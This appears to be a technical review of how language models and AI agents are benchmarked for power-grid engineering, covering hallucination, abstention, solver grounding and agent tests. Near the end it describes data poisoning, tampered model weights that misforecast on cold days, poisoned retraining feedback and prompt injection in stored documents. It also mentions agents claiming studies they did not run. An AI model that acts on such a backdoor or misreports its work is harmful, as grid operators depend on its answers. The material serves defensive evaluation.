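where *y*(*m*, *q*) is 1 if model *m* answered question *q* correctly and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all ten models and all *N* questions. There is no partial credit. In constraint verification, the models gave 87 correct answers out of 400, so *A* is 21.75 per cent.

| Category | All ten models | GPT-5.4 |
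|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 31.00% | 60.0% |
| Network topology | 30.00% | 70.0% |
| Constraint verification | 21.75% | 62.5% |
| False premises | 55.25% | 87.5% |
| Abstention | 58.75% | 87.5% |
| Overall | 39.35% | 73.5% |

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, scored highest in every category. GPT-5.1 followed with 61 per cent overall, and Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model that a utility could run on its own servers, scored 55 per cent. Six of the ten were open models with about 12 billion parameters or fewer, and the weakest of these got fewer than one answer in five right. The 39.35 per cent average depends heavily on the choice of models, so the score of the model inside a product is more useful to a buyer.

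Constraint verification is the category closest to an operator's question about whether the grid is secure. Even GPT-5.4 got 15 of the 40 questions in this category wrong, and it took a median of more than three minutes per answer.

In the abstention category, the models were right on 77.89 per cent of the 19 answerable questions but only 41.43 per cent of the 21 unanswerable ones. Chowdhury and colleagues average the two rates for a balanced score of 59.66 per cent, so that the proportion of unanswerable questions does not affect the result. A program that declined every question would have scored 52.5 per cent on strict correctness, which is higher than the scores of four of the ten models.

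#### How far the results carry

A strict correctness score does not show why an answer was wrong, so a score of 39.35 per cent does not mean that the models hallucinated in the other 60.65 per cent. A model could miss an overload because it invented a connection or made a mistake in a long calculation. The cause matters a great deal for choosing a fix, though hardly at all to a utility deciding whether to rely on an answer.

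Each model answered each question only once, so the results don't show how often its answers would change. For systems whose output varies, the tutorial on smart grids recommends a stricter measure, the share of scenarios in which all of several runs produce a valid solution.

With only 40 questions per category, the scores are also imprecise. GPT-5.4 answered 25 of the 40 constraint questions correctly, which gives a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 47 to 76 per cent. The false-premise category has only eight questions with valid premises, too few to show whether models reject valid premises as well.

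Many of the questions use small synthetic networks, such as a 6-bus or 10-bus system, while a real transmission grid can have thousands of buses. This difference in size probably makes the models' scores higher than they would be on a real grid. But Chowdhury and colleagues deliberately made the questions hard, and a commercial product would normally have tools and an instruction to decline when data are missing. The scores therefore don't predict any product's error rate. The questions are also public, so future models may have seen them in training. A utility that uses the method should write new questions about its own network.

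### Verified data and solvers

Chowdhury and colleagues then tested whether GPT-5.4 would do better when given reliable information, which is called grounding. One experiment used verified network data, and another used a power-flow solver.

#### Network data

When given authoritative data on which buses connect, the model answered 39 of the 40 topology questions correctly (97.5 per cent), up from 28 (70 per cent) without the data. The data corrected eleven wrong answers and didn't make any correct answer wrong.

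Nearly all of the gain came from 30 questions that required the model to remember the layout of standard IEEE test systems, which are example grids shared by researchers. The model went from 19 correct to 29 on these, and from nine to ten on the ten questions that already described the network. Its main weakness was evidently recall, and looking up the layout removed it. No model can be expected to remember a utility's private network, so a feature that answers questions about one needs the same kind of lookup. The benefit also depends on the utility's records being right.

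#### Siting generators

For the solver experiment, the researchers created 40 new cases on synthetic distribution feeders with 10 to 69 buses. In each case, the model had to place one to three generators to minimise power losses and voltage deviations. Each case had up to 2,278 possible combinations, and the researchers tried them all to find the true optimum.

GPT-5.4 proposed sites, the solver only calculated the resulting losses, voltages and limit violations, and the model used these results to make its next proposals. Every method could run the solver at most ten times per case. The optimality gap in the table is how much worse the chosen placement was than the best one, averaged over the cases.

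| Method | Optimum found | Mean optimality gap | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 20% | 9.41% | 147 s |
| GPT-5.4 and solver, one round | 42.5% | 10.98% | 79 s |
| GPT-5.4 and solver, two rounds | 55% | 3.81% | 177 s |
| GPT-5.4 and solver, five rounds | 70% | 2.91% | 445 s |
| Random choice and solver | 23% | 8.92% | 0.025 s |
| Simple heuristic and solver | 55% | 21.76% | 0.024 s |
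| Greedy search and solver | 35% | 3.29% | 0.024 s |

The other methods show how much the solver, rather than the language model, contributed to the rise from 20 to 70 per cent. Random choice with a solver did about as well as GPT-5.4 alone. A heuristic that ranks sites by the load downstream and the distance along the feeder reached 55 per cent, so the model's advantage over a fixed rule was 15 points, or six cases out of 40. Chance could easily explain a difference of that size if the two results came from separate sets of cases (*p* is about 0.17), but both methods were tested on the same cases, so a case-by-case comparison would be better.

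GPT-5.4 has a clearer advantage in how far its answers are from the optimum. The heuristic's average gap was more than seven times as large, so when it missed the optimum it was often far off. But greedy search, which adjusts its choices using earlier solver results, came close to GPT-5.4's average gap in a tiny fraction of the time.

An engineer with this task could try all 2,278 combinations instead of using any of these methods. If ten solver runs take about 0.024 seconds, this should take seconds, or perhaps a minute on the larger feeders, and it always finds the optimum. The experiment is still useful because it shows that a model can learn from a solver's feedback, and exhaustive search becomes impossible on bigger problems. When a vendor reports that its assistant improved after gaining access to a solver, the buyer should ask how well a simple rule performs with the same solver.

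### Newer models

No PS-HalluBench scores appear to be public for the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have released since GPT-5.4. Other tests from 2026 cover some newer models, mostly on power-flow calculations.

In *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation*, Chen, Huang and Sun (2026) tested three older models on a network of only three buses. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within 5 per cent of the right answer in 53 per cent of cases. The researchers found no model or prompt format reliable enough to replace a solver.

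The smart-grid tutorial tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on IEEE systems with 14 to 118 buses. It randomly changed the loads and generator settings so that the models could not recite published solutions. Without a solver, GPT-5.5's average error in the power flow on a line was 3 MW on the 14-bus system and 99 MW on the 118-bus system. In the two-line example above, an error of 99 MW would be nearly the whole rating of a line. GPT-5.4, the older model, had a smaller error of 54 MW on the 118-bus system. When the models called a solver and reported its results, their average errors were about 0.0025 MW or less.

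The tutorial also includes a check that needs no reference solution. The power entering a bus must equal the power leaving it, so a grader can add up the flows a model reports and see whether they balance. On the 118-bus system, GPT-5.5's figures were out of balance by an average of 83 MW per bus. A utility can run this check on any answer that lists flows, even during normal operation.

The wrong measure of success can also mislead graders. In another of the tutorial's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scheduled electric vehicle charging without a solver and produced a bill of $63 a day, against $101 for the optimal schedule. The bill was lower because the model's schedule left 265 kWh of the requested energy undelivered, compared with 28 kWh in the optimal schedule.

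In *VeraGrid-Agent*, Tripathi, Mohsenian-Rad and Raissi (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, on 150 multiple-choice questions about an 8-bus feeder. The models scored 41 to 49 per cent without a solver and 97 to 100 per cent with one. Each question had four options, so a model that could solve only about 27 per cent of the questions and guessed at random on the rest would score 45 per cent on average.

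With the solver, the seven models made eight errors in 1,050 answers. In one case the model never called the solver, and in the other seven the solver ran properly but the model misinterpreted its output. Typical mistakes were counting the losses at only one end of a line, or confusing the solar power a generator delivered with the power it had to hold back. These errors are hard for a reviewer to spot because the figure in the answer may appear in the solver's output but represent a different quantity from the one requested.

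This is also a reason to doubt claims that a design rules out hallucination. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026), which does research for utilities, presented aLLarMa, an assistant for grid alarms. According to its slides, the system keeps operational data separate from the language model, and its guardrails "eliminate hallucinations". Separating the data may well stop the model from altering a reading, but it does not obviously stop the model from misinterpreting one, so a buyer should still ask for a count of errors.

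Some tasks have no solver that can check the language model's answer. When a model forecasts a wind turbine's output, the tutorial's software can check only that the forecast has the right format and that each value lies between zero and the turbine's 1,500 kW maximum, so a forecast of 900 kW for a windless day would pass. To find out whether a forecast is accurate, engineers have to wait and compare it with the turbine's actual output.

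### How the form of a question changes the score

Multiple-choice tests are easy to grade, but operators ask open-ended questions. EPRI's *How Accurate Are Today’s Generative AI Models* (2025) describes a benchmark of questions written and reviewed by 94 specialists across 35 areas of the power sector. Leading models scored 83 to 86 per cent on multiple choice. Accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points when the models had to write their own answers, and the top models scored 46 to 71 per cent on expert-level questions.

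Access to web search raised scores by only 2 to 4 per cent and brought in some misleading material. EPRI Journal therefore advises utilities to test the retrieval step separately, since a small average gain can hide questions on which a bad source made the answer worse. Unlike PS-HalluBench, EPRI's benchmark runs each model several times and gives confidence intervals. EPRI now publishes the results on a website called *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub* and updates it as it evaluates new models. The benchmark measures general knowledge of the sector, though, so a model that correctly answers questions about relay protection theory may still be wrong about how a particular utility sets its relays.

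### Testing abstention

A good abstention test uses pairs of questions. In the N-1 example, one version gives both lines' ratings and the other leaves out line B's. The assistant should answer the complete version and name the missing rating in the other. Engineers report a separate rate for each version because a single average could hide that an assistant always answers or always declines. They can also supply two conflicting ratings for the same line and see whether the assistant points out the conflict or silently picks one.

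The smart-grid tutorial defines a safe-failure rate for features that use a solver. It measures how often, after the solver's result fails verification, the system states the failure and its cause instead of reporting numbers. Engineers can trigger such failures by giving the solver a problem with no solution, such as a load that the available lines cannot supply.

Scoring abstentions automatically is hard because a model can decline in many ways. A human reviewer who checked the automatic scoring in *FATHOMS-RAG* (2025), a framework for testing retrieval systems, found that the software had not recognised "the provided excerpt does not contain" as an abstention. A correct refusal could then count as a hallucination, and a vendor could improve its score just by rewording its refusals.

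Some evaluations also put refusals and failures in the same figure. In *AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations*, Mercier, de Costa and colleagues (2026) report that the share of "failed or abstained" responses fell from 14 to 7 per cent with their assistant in a pilot at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility. The drop could mean fewer useless answers or fewer refusals when the assistant should have refused, and the combined figure doesn't show which.

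### Answers drawn from a utility's own procedures

An assistant that searches procedures has no solver to check it, so reviewers compare its answers with the documents. If it tells a technician to close a valve, wait ten minutes and restart a pump, the reviewer splits this into three claims and checks whether the cited passage supports, contradicts or does not mention each one. The reviewer then checks that the procedure is current and applies to that pump, and that the answer has not left out a step, such as venting the pipe, which the claim-by-claim check would miss.

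Engineers should also record whether the search found the right passage. If it didn't, they need to improve the search. If it did and the answer is still wrong, the model misused the passage, a fault that *PowerBench* (2026) reports is common in agents.

*GridCodex* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a system's answers can closely match its sources and still be poor. The study used 148 questions about grid codes, the technical rules for connecting to a grid, from Hong Kong, the Netherlands, the European Union and Bangladesh. On the Dutch questions, an ordinary retrieval system scored 0.978 out of 1 for consistency with the passages it retrieved. But its top 30 passages contained the necessary information only 10 per cent of the time, and its answer quality was 0.519, lower than the 0.602 that a model scored without any documents. An improved search found the necessary information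 92 per cent of the time and raised answer quality to 0.852, while the consistency score hardly changed. The same language model wrote and scored the answers, so the exact values deserve some caution.

In *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents* (2026), an automatic judge marked 38 of 200 answers as correct even though the retrieved material did not fully cover them. A safety reviewer could not confirm these answers from that material alone and would have to check them separately.

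The judge marked another 38 answers as wrong, but most of them were well supported and differed from the reference mainly in wording. One gave the correct volume of a reactor's pressuriser but was marked wrong because it also gave the volume of one section. Only two of the 200 answers made claims that the material clearly did not support. The answers therefore had an error rate of 19 per cent but a hallucination rate of 1 per cent.

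#### A pilot at a utility

The Ontario pilot is a rare measured study of this kind inside a utility. The assistant answers questions from vendors' manuals, descriptions of database fields and the company's own procedures, and links each answer to its source. Mercier and colleagues compared it with the existing practice, searching by hand. Reviewers accepted the sourcing of 16 of 20 answers produced with the assistant and 12 of 20 produced without it. Nine participants also finished their tasks faster with it, in a median of 8.3 minutes instead of 14.2.

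The difference in sourcing could easily be due to chance (the reported *p*-value is 0.168). A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for 16 out of 20 is about 58 to 92 per cent, so the assistant's sources could plausibly fail review in four answers out of ten. The manual baseline is still useful because it shows that people also often fail to find proper support for an answer.

Out-of-date procedures caused some of the failures in the pilot. Checking whether the source supports the answer cannot catch these failures, since the answer matches the outdated document. The utility therefore loads new versions of documents into a separate copy of the system, runs a fixed set of questions, and releases the update only if the answers pass. Engineers could add questions whose answers changed in the latest revision, to see whether the assistant still quotes the old version.

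#### Imprecise questions and missing procedures

People under pressure rarely phrase a question the way the manual does. Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026), in *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, accounted for this in a test based on the manuals of Fincantieri, an Italian shipbuilder. They chose 25 sets of fault symptoms and wrote four questions for each. Two used the manual's technical terms and two used vaguer synonyms. In each pair, one question also named the right document. All four questions have the same correct answer, so any difference in the results comes from the wording.

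The search step was often imprecise because many procedures share the same symptoms. The right passage was sometimes not at the top of the results and sometimes missing from them. The language model could partly compensate, but Rossi and colleagues conclude that the assistant must always show its sources so that operators can cross-check.

The test also included faults whose procedures were not in the documents, and the assistant sometimes worked out a correct procedure from related material. That may be welcome on a ship far from port, but in a power plant, where staff must follow approved procedures, the same answer would be unsupported even if it worked. The utility has to decide how to grade such answers before the test starts, or its graders will mark the same answer differently.

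#### Automatic judges

Checking claims by hand is slow, so developers often use another language model to do it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared three such judges with human labels on a set of general answers, not power-system ones. The judge built on Qwen correctly identified only 25.6 per cent of the answers that people had marked as free of hallucination, the one built on Llama 21.6 per cent, and the one built on Gemma 2.3 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was between 0.03 and 0.32 for the judges and the human labels. The two human graders of PS-HalluBench reached a kappa of 0.95, though they were grading short engineering answers with precise marking rules.

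The three judges ranked the methods for repairing answers in the same order, so a judge may be good enough to compare two versions of a product, but it is much less suitable for estimating an error rate. Before relying on a judge, a utility should have its own engineers label a sample of answers and check how many good answers the judge rejects and how many bad ones it passes. A judge that flags almost everything will catch most hallucinations, but staff who review its false alarms may soon stop reading them.

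## Testing AI agents that run engineering tools

An agent's final answer shows only the last step of its work. The agent may have studied the wrong hour, called the wrong tool, misread a valid result, broken a rule or reported work it did not do, and some of these mistakes can still lead to the right number.

Huang, Kapoor and Louise (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment*, tested how often a model's correct answers were backed by sound calculations. In 71 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had to rebuild a published state of a grid, without tools, and report one value from it. The model gave the right value in 21 tasks, but the researchers could confirm the calculation in only three of those. An engineer who relied on one of the other 18 answers would have no study to show a regulator. Those answers were not necessarily guesses, though,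 because the check required the voltage at every bus to match the researchers' own solution almost exactly.

### One contingency study, step by step

Suppose a power station is connected to a town only by three parallel lines, A, B and C, which can carry 100 MW each. A crew will take line C out of service tomorrow, and a planner asks an agent whether the connection will still meet the N-1 requirement at 6 p.m., when the forecast demand is 150 MW. It will not, because A and B will carry 75 MW each, and if either trips, the other will have to carry all 150 MW, which exceeds its 100 MW limit.

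| Step | Possible error | Record that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the case | The agent loads 3 a.m., when demand is only 80 MW | Date and hour in the tool call |
| Apply the planned outage | It leaves line C in service | The grid state at the moment the solver ran |
| Choose the calculation | It runs an ordinary power flow and never removes A or B | Type of study in the log |
| Run the solver | The calculation finds no solution, and the agent treats this as "no overloads" | Solver status |
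| Read the result | It quotes the 75 MW from before the fault, not the 150 MW after it | Saved solver output, next to the answer |
| Keep to the rules | It starts an action that needs the planner's approval | Approval record and list of executed actions |
| Report | It claims to have tested the loss of both lines but tested only one | List of completed runs, next to the report |

Each of the first five errors leads the agent to reply that the connection is secure. That reply is wrong here, so a grader would notice. But if demand at 6 p.m. were 90 MW, the same reply would be correct, and an agent that made any of these errors would get full marks.

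Records of what an agent did are useful only if ordinary software keeps them, because the agent's own account may be false.

### PowerAgentBench-SS

In June 2026, Mylonas and colleagues published PowerAgentBench-SS, a benchmark for agents that search for dangerous outages. Its pilot uses a standard 39-bus test grid with 46 branches (lines and transformers) that can fail. The agent looks for the worst cases in which two branches fail together. It can run the solver on only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs, and then submits a ranked list of 20. The limit is artificial on a grid this small, where the researchers calculate every pair, but a grid with 5,000 branches has about 12.5 million pairs.

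The agent receives the grid data, the limits within which it may change the power stations' output, and six tools. One summarises the case. Two rank the pairs using quick estimates, based either on how heavily loaded the branches were before the outage or on roughly how the power would shift afterwards. A fourth runs the solver on the pairs the agent picks, which counts against the budget, and stores each result as evidence. The fifth changes the power stations' output, and the sixth submits the report. The agent sends every command as structured text, which separate software checks, carries out and logs.

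The agent never sees the evaluator. After the agent submits, the evaluator calculates all 1,035 pairs, identifies the true worst 20, and recalculates the grid with the agent's proposed changes. It then counts separately how many of the worst 20 the agent tested, how many it submitted, and how many it both tested and submitted.

| Method | Pairs tested (average) | Worst 20 found | Worst 20 found and reported |
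|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: most heavily loaded branches first | 80 | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Command-R 35B | 19 | 13.1% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Random choice | 80 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 28 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The separate counts explain failures that a single score would hide. Command-R found more of the worst pairs than Qwen3.5 while using a quarter as many solver runs, but it submitted a report in only one of its eight attempts. Qwen3.5 made no procedural mistakes, but it evidently tested the top of the second ranking list, which was the poorer of the two, because its results match those of a script that does this.

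All the language models had access to the better list, but none did as well as the fixed rule that uses it, and none tried to relieve the overloads. To check the scoring, the researchers also ran a script that submitted pairs from the better list without testing any of them. It scored zero for reported evidence.

The benchmark also defines a false-safe rate, the share of dangerous pairs missing from the agent's list of tested and submitted pairs. In the pilot, 52 pairs count as dangerous but a report can list only 20, so even a perfect agent would have a false-safe rate of 62 per cent. A utility that uses this measure should let the agent report as many cases as it finds.

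The pilot's solver uses a simplified calculation that covers overloads and sections cut off from the grid, but not voltage limits. An agent could therefore perform perfectly in the pilot and still miss a voltage collapse.

### Power Systems Agent Benchmark

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) covers far more kinds of work, though in less depth. It has 41 types of task in eight areas, including short circuits, relay settings, battery scheduling and restoring power after a fault. The agent reads a task file and writes a solution file. A fixed program then recalculates the relevant quantities and checks the solution against the task's hard limits. A schedule that overcharges a battery even slightly scores zero. A solution that meets every limit scores between 0 and 1, depending on how close it is to the best known solution. The agent may explain its answer, but the explanation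 does not affect the score.

In June 2026, Trashchenkov tested each of three agents on two cases per type of task, one public and one newly generated. A generator creates the new cases from a secret number, so anyone can inspect the method without learning the questions.

| Agent and model | Public cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 0.973 | 0.995 |
| Cursor with Composer 2.5 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
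| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.951 | 0.973 |

The agents did no worse on the new cases, so there is no sign that they had memorised the public ones. But the best agents scored too close to the maximum to be ranked. The benchmark is more useful for comparing four other models that a utility might choose for cost or confidentiality, which averaged 0.66 to 0.93 on the public cases when run in OpenCode. All four did worse in Aider, a program designed for editing code, and GLM-4.6 fell from 0.78 to 0.44. A utility therefore has to test the model together with the software it will run in. The errors included a fault current a thousand times too small, which could lead an engineer to choose a circuit breaker that cannot interrupt the real current.

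One case revealed a mistake in the benchmark. All three agents named the same faulted section of a line, and the evaluator marked them wrong, even though their answer agreed with the fault indicators and the customers' complaints. The evaluator's answer was wrong because its code placed one indicator on the wrong side of the fault. The benchmark's reference solver used the same code, so it could not expose the error. Trashchenkov recommends treating any failure that all agents share as a possible error in the test and inspecting it. For a vehicle-charging task, inspection showed that the test was correct and all three agents were wrong.

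The tasks are small, and none requires the agent to operate professional grid software, so an agent that scores 1.0 may still be unable to load the right case into a utility's planning program.

### PowerBench

In the grid benchmarks above, the agent receives the right case at the start. At a utility, it would often have to find the case among thousands of records. *PowerBench* tests this with two years of data for 761 fictional devices, generated using language models and fixed rules. The data includes 13.35 million hourly records and 24,939 documents. The 300 questions give only clues to the right records. For example, the agent may have to find a device's inspection report, work out which measurements the report calls into question, and trace how they changed afterwards. Other questions require it to reapply a fault rule under the conditions described in a report, or to compare several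 devices. The agent has 50 tool calls and 300 seconds per question.

The test covered nine models and counted an answer as correct only if every part was right. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score across the three kinds of question, 74.2 per cent. It scored 85.0 per cent on questions about changes over time and 88.9 per cent on fault rules, but only 48.7 per cent on comparisons. It filled in 74.0 per cent of the individual fields in the comparisons correctly, so many of its wrong answers were partly right. Doubao-Seed-Evolving had the highest score on changes over time, 86.7 per cent, but answered no comparisons correctly.

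The logs help show where the models failed. On the fault-rule questions, Qwen3.8-Max found 90.6 per cent of the sources it needed but read only 40.7 per cent of the necessary content, because 81 per cent of its tool calls returned errors. Better tool handling might fix much of this problem. On the questions about changes over time, DeepSeek-V4-Pro read 95.7 per cent of the content it needed but still got half the answers wrong, which suggests faulty reasoning or calculation.

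The researchers draw the same conclusion about comparisons from Kimi K3, which scored 2.7 per cent although 97 per cent of its tool calls succeeded. This result is weaker evidence, because the model read only 68 per cent of the content it needed. Leaving out one device can make a comparison wrong, so missing content may explain many of its failures.

The same rules generate the data and check the answers, so grading is exact, but the data lacks the contradictory notes and mislabelled equipment found in real archives. The researchers warn against treating the scores as a measure of accuracy at any particular utility.

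### What the benchmarks detect

| Error | PowerAgentBench-SS | Power Systems Agent Benchmark | PowerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent studies the wrong case or record | No, the grid state is fixed | No, the case is fixed | Yes |
| Tool calls fail or repeat earlier work | Yes | No | Failed calls only |
| Proposed solution breaks a physical limit | Overloads only | Yes, on small cases | No |
| Agent claims a result it did not test | Yes | No | Partly, from the log |
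| Written summary misleads the reader | No | No | No |

The gap in the bottom row matters because operators read summaries. All three benchmarks score only structured fields, which software can grade exactly, so none would detect an agent that lists an overload correctly but describes it as minor in its summary.

### A control-room assistant under test

In September 2026, Mylonas and colleagues published their test of the assistant for the Greek transmission network. They wrote 118 tasks and ran each five times, for 590 runs. The tasks include ordinary questions, requests that need approval, malformed requests, missing data, broken services and hostile inputs such as prompt injection. A program then rebuilt each run from the stored log and checked it against four rules. The assistant may use only listed tools, must stay within five steps, needs approval for certain actions, and may give a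 number only if the software layer around the model took it from recorded data.

All four rules held in every run, but the assistant completed the task in 93.7 per cent of runs. Eleven of the failures were wrong choices that the layer allowed. In five, the model retrieved a similar but wrong data series, such as forecast generation when the operator had asked for forecast load. In three it picked a neighbouring hour, in two a neighbouring day, and in one it returned the wrong number of notifications. Every figure in these answers was genuine. The answers also show the source and time, so an operator could notice the error, but the study did not measure how often operators would.

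In three other runs, the operator asked to simulate the loss of two lines, but the assistant proposed simulating the loss of only one. The approval step held back each proposal as designed, but an operator who approved one without reading it closely would have received a valid study of the wrong outage.

The researchers also switched off the protections one at a time. This is a good test because a protection's perfect record means little if the results are the same without it. With the request-format check off, 18 of 36 malformed requests reached execution, and with the step limit off, one run made 14 tool calls.

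The main model in this study was Mistral-Nemo 12B, which found 1.3 per cent of the worst outages in the June benchmark. Its results in the two tests differ mostly because the assistant usually has to pick one of nine tools and fill in a date, while the benchmark requires a search strategy. A utility that approves a model for the first kind of task has learned little about how it would perform on the second. The Greek test is also limited because the developers tested their own system, only 87 of the 118 requests have distinct wording, and the 12 multi-step tasks all use the same sequence of two tools.

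### A system for grid-connection studies

A connection study decides where a new power station or large customer can join the grid and what reinforcement the grid then needs. Huang and colleagues tested Grid Studio, their agent for this work, on 519 tasks from eight published benchmark families, with grids of 4 to 9,241 buses. A task is a "strict pass" only if the answer is within tolerance and the record shows the required study on the required grid state, with nothing else changed. For Grid Studio, the researchers replay its tool calls to check this. For most of the other systems, they compare the solved grid state that the system reports with their own solution. The overall score is

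*E* = 0.25*c* + 0.25*A* + 0.5*P*

where *c* is the average closeness of the answers to the right values, *A* the share of right answers and *P* the share of strict passes. A right answer without verified work earns half a point. A wrong answer earns at most a quarter, but that quarter can be easy to get, since most grid voltages are close to their nominal value and a guess of exactly the nominal value is never far off.

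| System | Score | Strict passes on the 109 tasks above 2,000 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Grid Studio | 99.9% | 108 |
| Power-Agent | 99.4% | 106 |
| Codex CLI with GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.4% | 90 |
| Claude Code | 85.4% | 74 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol without tools | 40.8% | 0 |

Codex CLI and Power-Agent have the same overall score, but Codex CLI failed many more of the large-grid tasks. The overall score does not reflect this difference because it weights each benchmark family equally, and all of Codex CLI's failures are in one family. The right-hand column is more useful to a utility with a large grid.

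Grid Studio's lead over Power-Agent is small, and its developers had some advantages. When a benchmark required a study that Grid Studio could not yet do, they extended its tools and ran the benchmark again. They also wrote 130 of the 519 questions, including all those listed under PowerAgentBench-SS and Power Systems Agent Benchmark. Their PowerAgentBench-SS questions cover the loss of one element, while the original benchmark involves a search among pairs, so Grid Studio's 100 per cent can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 30 per cent on the original.

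A separate test was closer to a real connection study. In each of five cases, the agent designed the grid reinforcement twice alone and twice with an optimiser, a program that searches for the cheapest set of works. An independent N-1 check confirmed that both approaches removed every overload the new projects caused. But a pass-or-fail check for overloads would not have shown the difference in cost for a 500 MW project on a 118-bus grid, where the agent's own designs cost $173 million on average, compared with $71 million with the optimiser.

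### What software can check and what people must judge

Fixed software can enforce any rule that engineers can state exactly. It can refuse unlisted tools, nonexistent dates and unapproved actions. It can stop the agent after a set number of steps, reject an answer when the solver failed, and compare the outages in the report with those in the log. Before anyone uses a proposed switching plan, it can also run a fresh power flow that the agent cannot influence. In the Greek assistant, the checks on each request took 12 to 16 milliseconds, which is too short a delay to justify leaving them out.

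Other questions need an engineer. The engineer judges whether the forecast is a sensible basis for tomorrow's study or a heatwave will make it too low, and whether the study should treat two lines on the same towers as a single loss. The engineer also checks whether a power station can change its output as fast as the plan assumes, and whether the summary puts the serious overload first.

Once an agent is in service, software can only partly check whether it chose the right case. During a test, software can detect that the agent loaded 3 a.m. instead of 6 p.m. because the test's writer recorded the right hour. In service, the only record of the right hour is the planner's request, which the agent may have misread. Fixed rules can help prevent some of these errors. Mylonas and colleagues plan to keep a list of data series that are easy to confuse, so that the layer asks the operator which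 one they meant. Engineers could also have the software show the date, hour and planned outages above every answer so that the planner can check them quickly.

### Does a reliable solver make the agent reliable?

Vendors can reasonably argue that a solver makes an AI agent more accurate, because it removes the arithmetic errors that language models make on large grids. Huang and colleagues' results support this. Claude Code scored 85.4 per cent when it had to write its own power-flow code. Power-Agent, which is the same program and model with a ready-made solver and written procedures added, scored 99.4 per cent. The solver's contribution to this gain cannot be separated from that of the procedures, because the test added both together.

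But a solver guarantees only that the calculation it is given is done correctly. In the example with three lines, if the agent runs the calculation for 3 a.m., the solver correctly returns 80 MW on the surviving line, but the planner still gets a false assurance about 6 p.m. The solver in PowerAgentBench-SS gave exact results within its simplified model for every pair that GPT-5.5 tested. GPT-5.5 still missed 70 per cent of the worst pairs, mostly because it never tested them. An agent can also misread the solver's output, as happened in a few of the multiple-choice answers on the 8-bus feeder.

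The solver's model may be incomplete too. A program that ignores voltage limits will report a grid as secure when its voltages are too low, and the misplaced fault indicator in Trashchenkov's evaluator shows that deterministic code can give the same wrong answer every time. Engineers should therefore test the solver against known cases, as they always have, then separately test whether the agent picks the right case, states its assumptions and reports the result faithfully.

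### Average success and success every time

Suppose an agent completes a study correctly in 90 per cent of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is 99.999 per cent, but the chance that all five succeed is only 59 per cent. The higher figure is relevant if a check, such as a power-flow comparison of the five proposed plans, can reliably pick out a successful run. If the operator uses whatever the agent returns, the lower figure is more relevant. Researchers use the term pass^k for the chance that all *k* runs succeed.

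Some tasks are harder than others, so real runs are not independent. In the Greek study, 37 of the 590 runs failed or gave an answer the software could not grade. If those runs were spread as widely as possible, 37 tasks had one bad run each, and only 81 of the 118 tasks (69 per cent) succeeded all five times. If they were concentrated as far as the results for each category allow, 107 tasks (91 per cent) succeeded all five times. The average success rate is 93.7 per cent either way. But engineers can find and block a task that always fails, whereas one that fails one time in five will often pass a single acceptance test.

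A utility should repeat each study both unchanged and with small changes to the load, the wording and the planned outages, because an agent's results can vary between similar cases. GPT-5.5's 30 per cent in PowerAgentBench-SS is an average over eight versions of the same grid with slightly different load and generation, and the standard deviation was 21 percentage points. The model's settings also affect results. When Mylonas and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, from 0 to 0.7, correct tool selection fell from 96.8 to 91.9 per cent.

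If the Greek assistant never broke a rule that applied in all 590 runs, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that it follows that rule at least 99.5 per cent of the time. Only 75 runs tested whether it obeyed the approval procedure in full, so even with no failures in those runs, the same level of confidence applies only to a rate of at least 96.1 per cent. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the runs repeat the same task.

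Testers also need a rule for when to repeat a failed run. Trashchenkov's software repeats a run only if something outside the agent caused the failure, such as a dropped connection, and it records every attempt. If testers also repeated runs in which the agent got the answer wrong, they would be measuring whether it can ever succeed, and the published score would overstate how often the agent succeeds for an operator who asks once.

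## Data poisoning and falsified inputs

An agent can give a dangerous answer if someone has falsified its input data, even when it chooses the right study, runs it correctly and reports the results faithfully. Engineers cannot estimate this risk from an ordinary error rate, because an attacker chooses which cases go wrong.

### What someone could alter, and when

Poisoned training data or documents keep causing errors until someone finds and removes them. Errors from falsified inputs stop when the false readings stop, because the model itself is sound. An attacker could also alter a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) treats this separately from poisoned data and describes supply-chain attacks, in which altered models reach many customers.

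| What changes | When | Grid example | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Before training | Records of failing transformers carry the label "healthy", so a maintenance model learns to ignore the warning signs | A contractor who labels records, or an intruder in the utility's data archive |
| Model weights | Between training and installation, or in an update | A forecasting model works normally except on very cold days, when it predicts too little demand | An employee of the vendor, or an intruder in its update system |
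| Stored documents | At any time in service | A procedure names the wrong isolation switch, and the assistant quotes it | A utility employee or contractor with editing rights |
| Feedback used for retraining | In service, with effect after the next retraining | Someone keeps marking genuine alarms as false, so the next version suppresses them | An authorised user, or an intruder with a stolen login |
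| Live measurements | At the moment of use | A line appears to carry less power than it does, and the software recommends adding load | An intruder on the communication link, or a technician at the meter |

A stored document can also carry a prompt injection, which needs its own tests.

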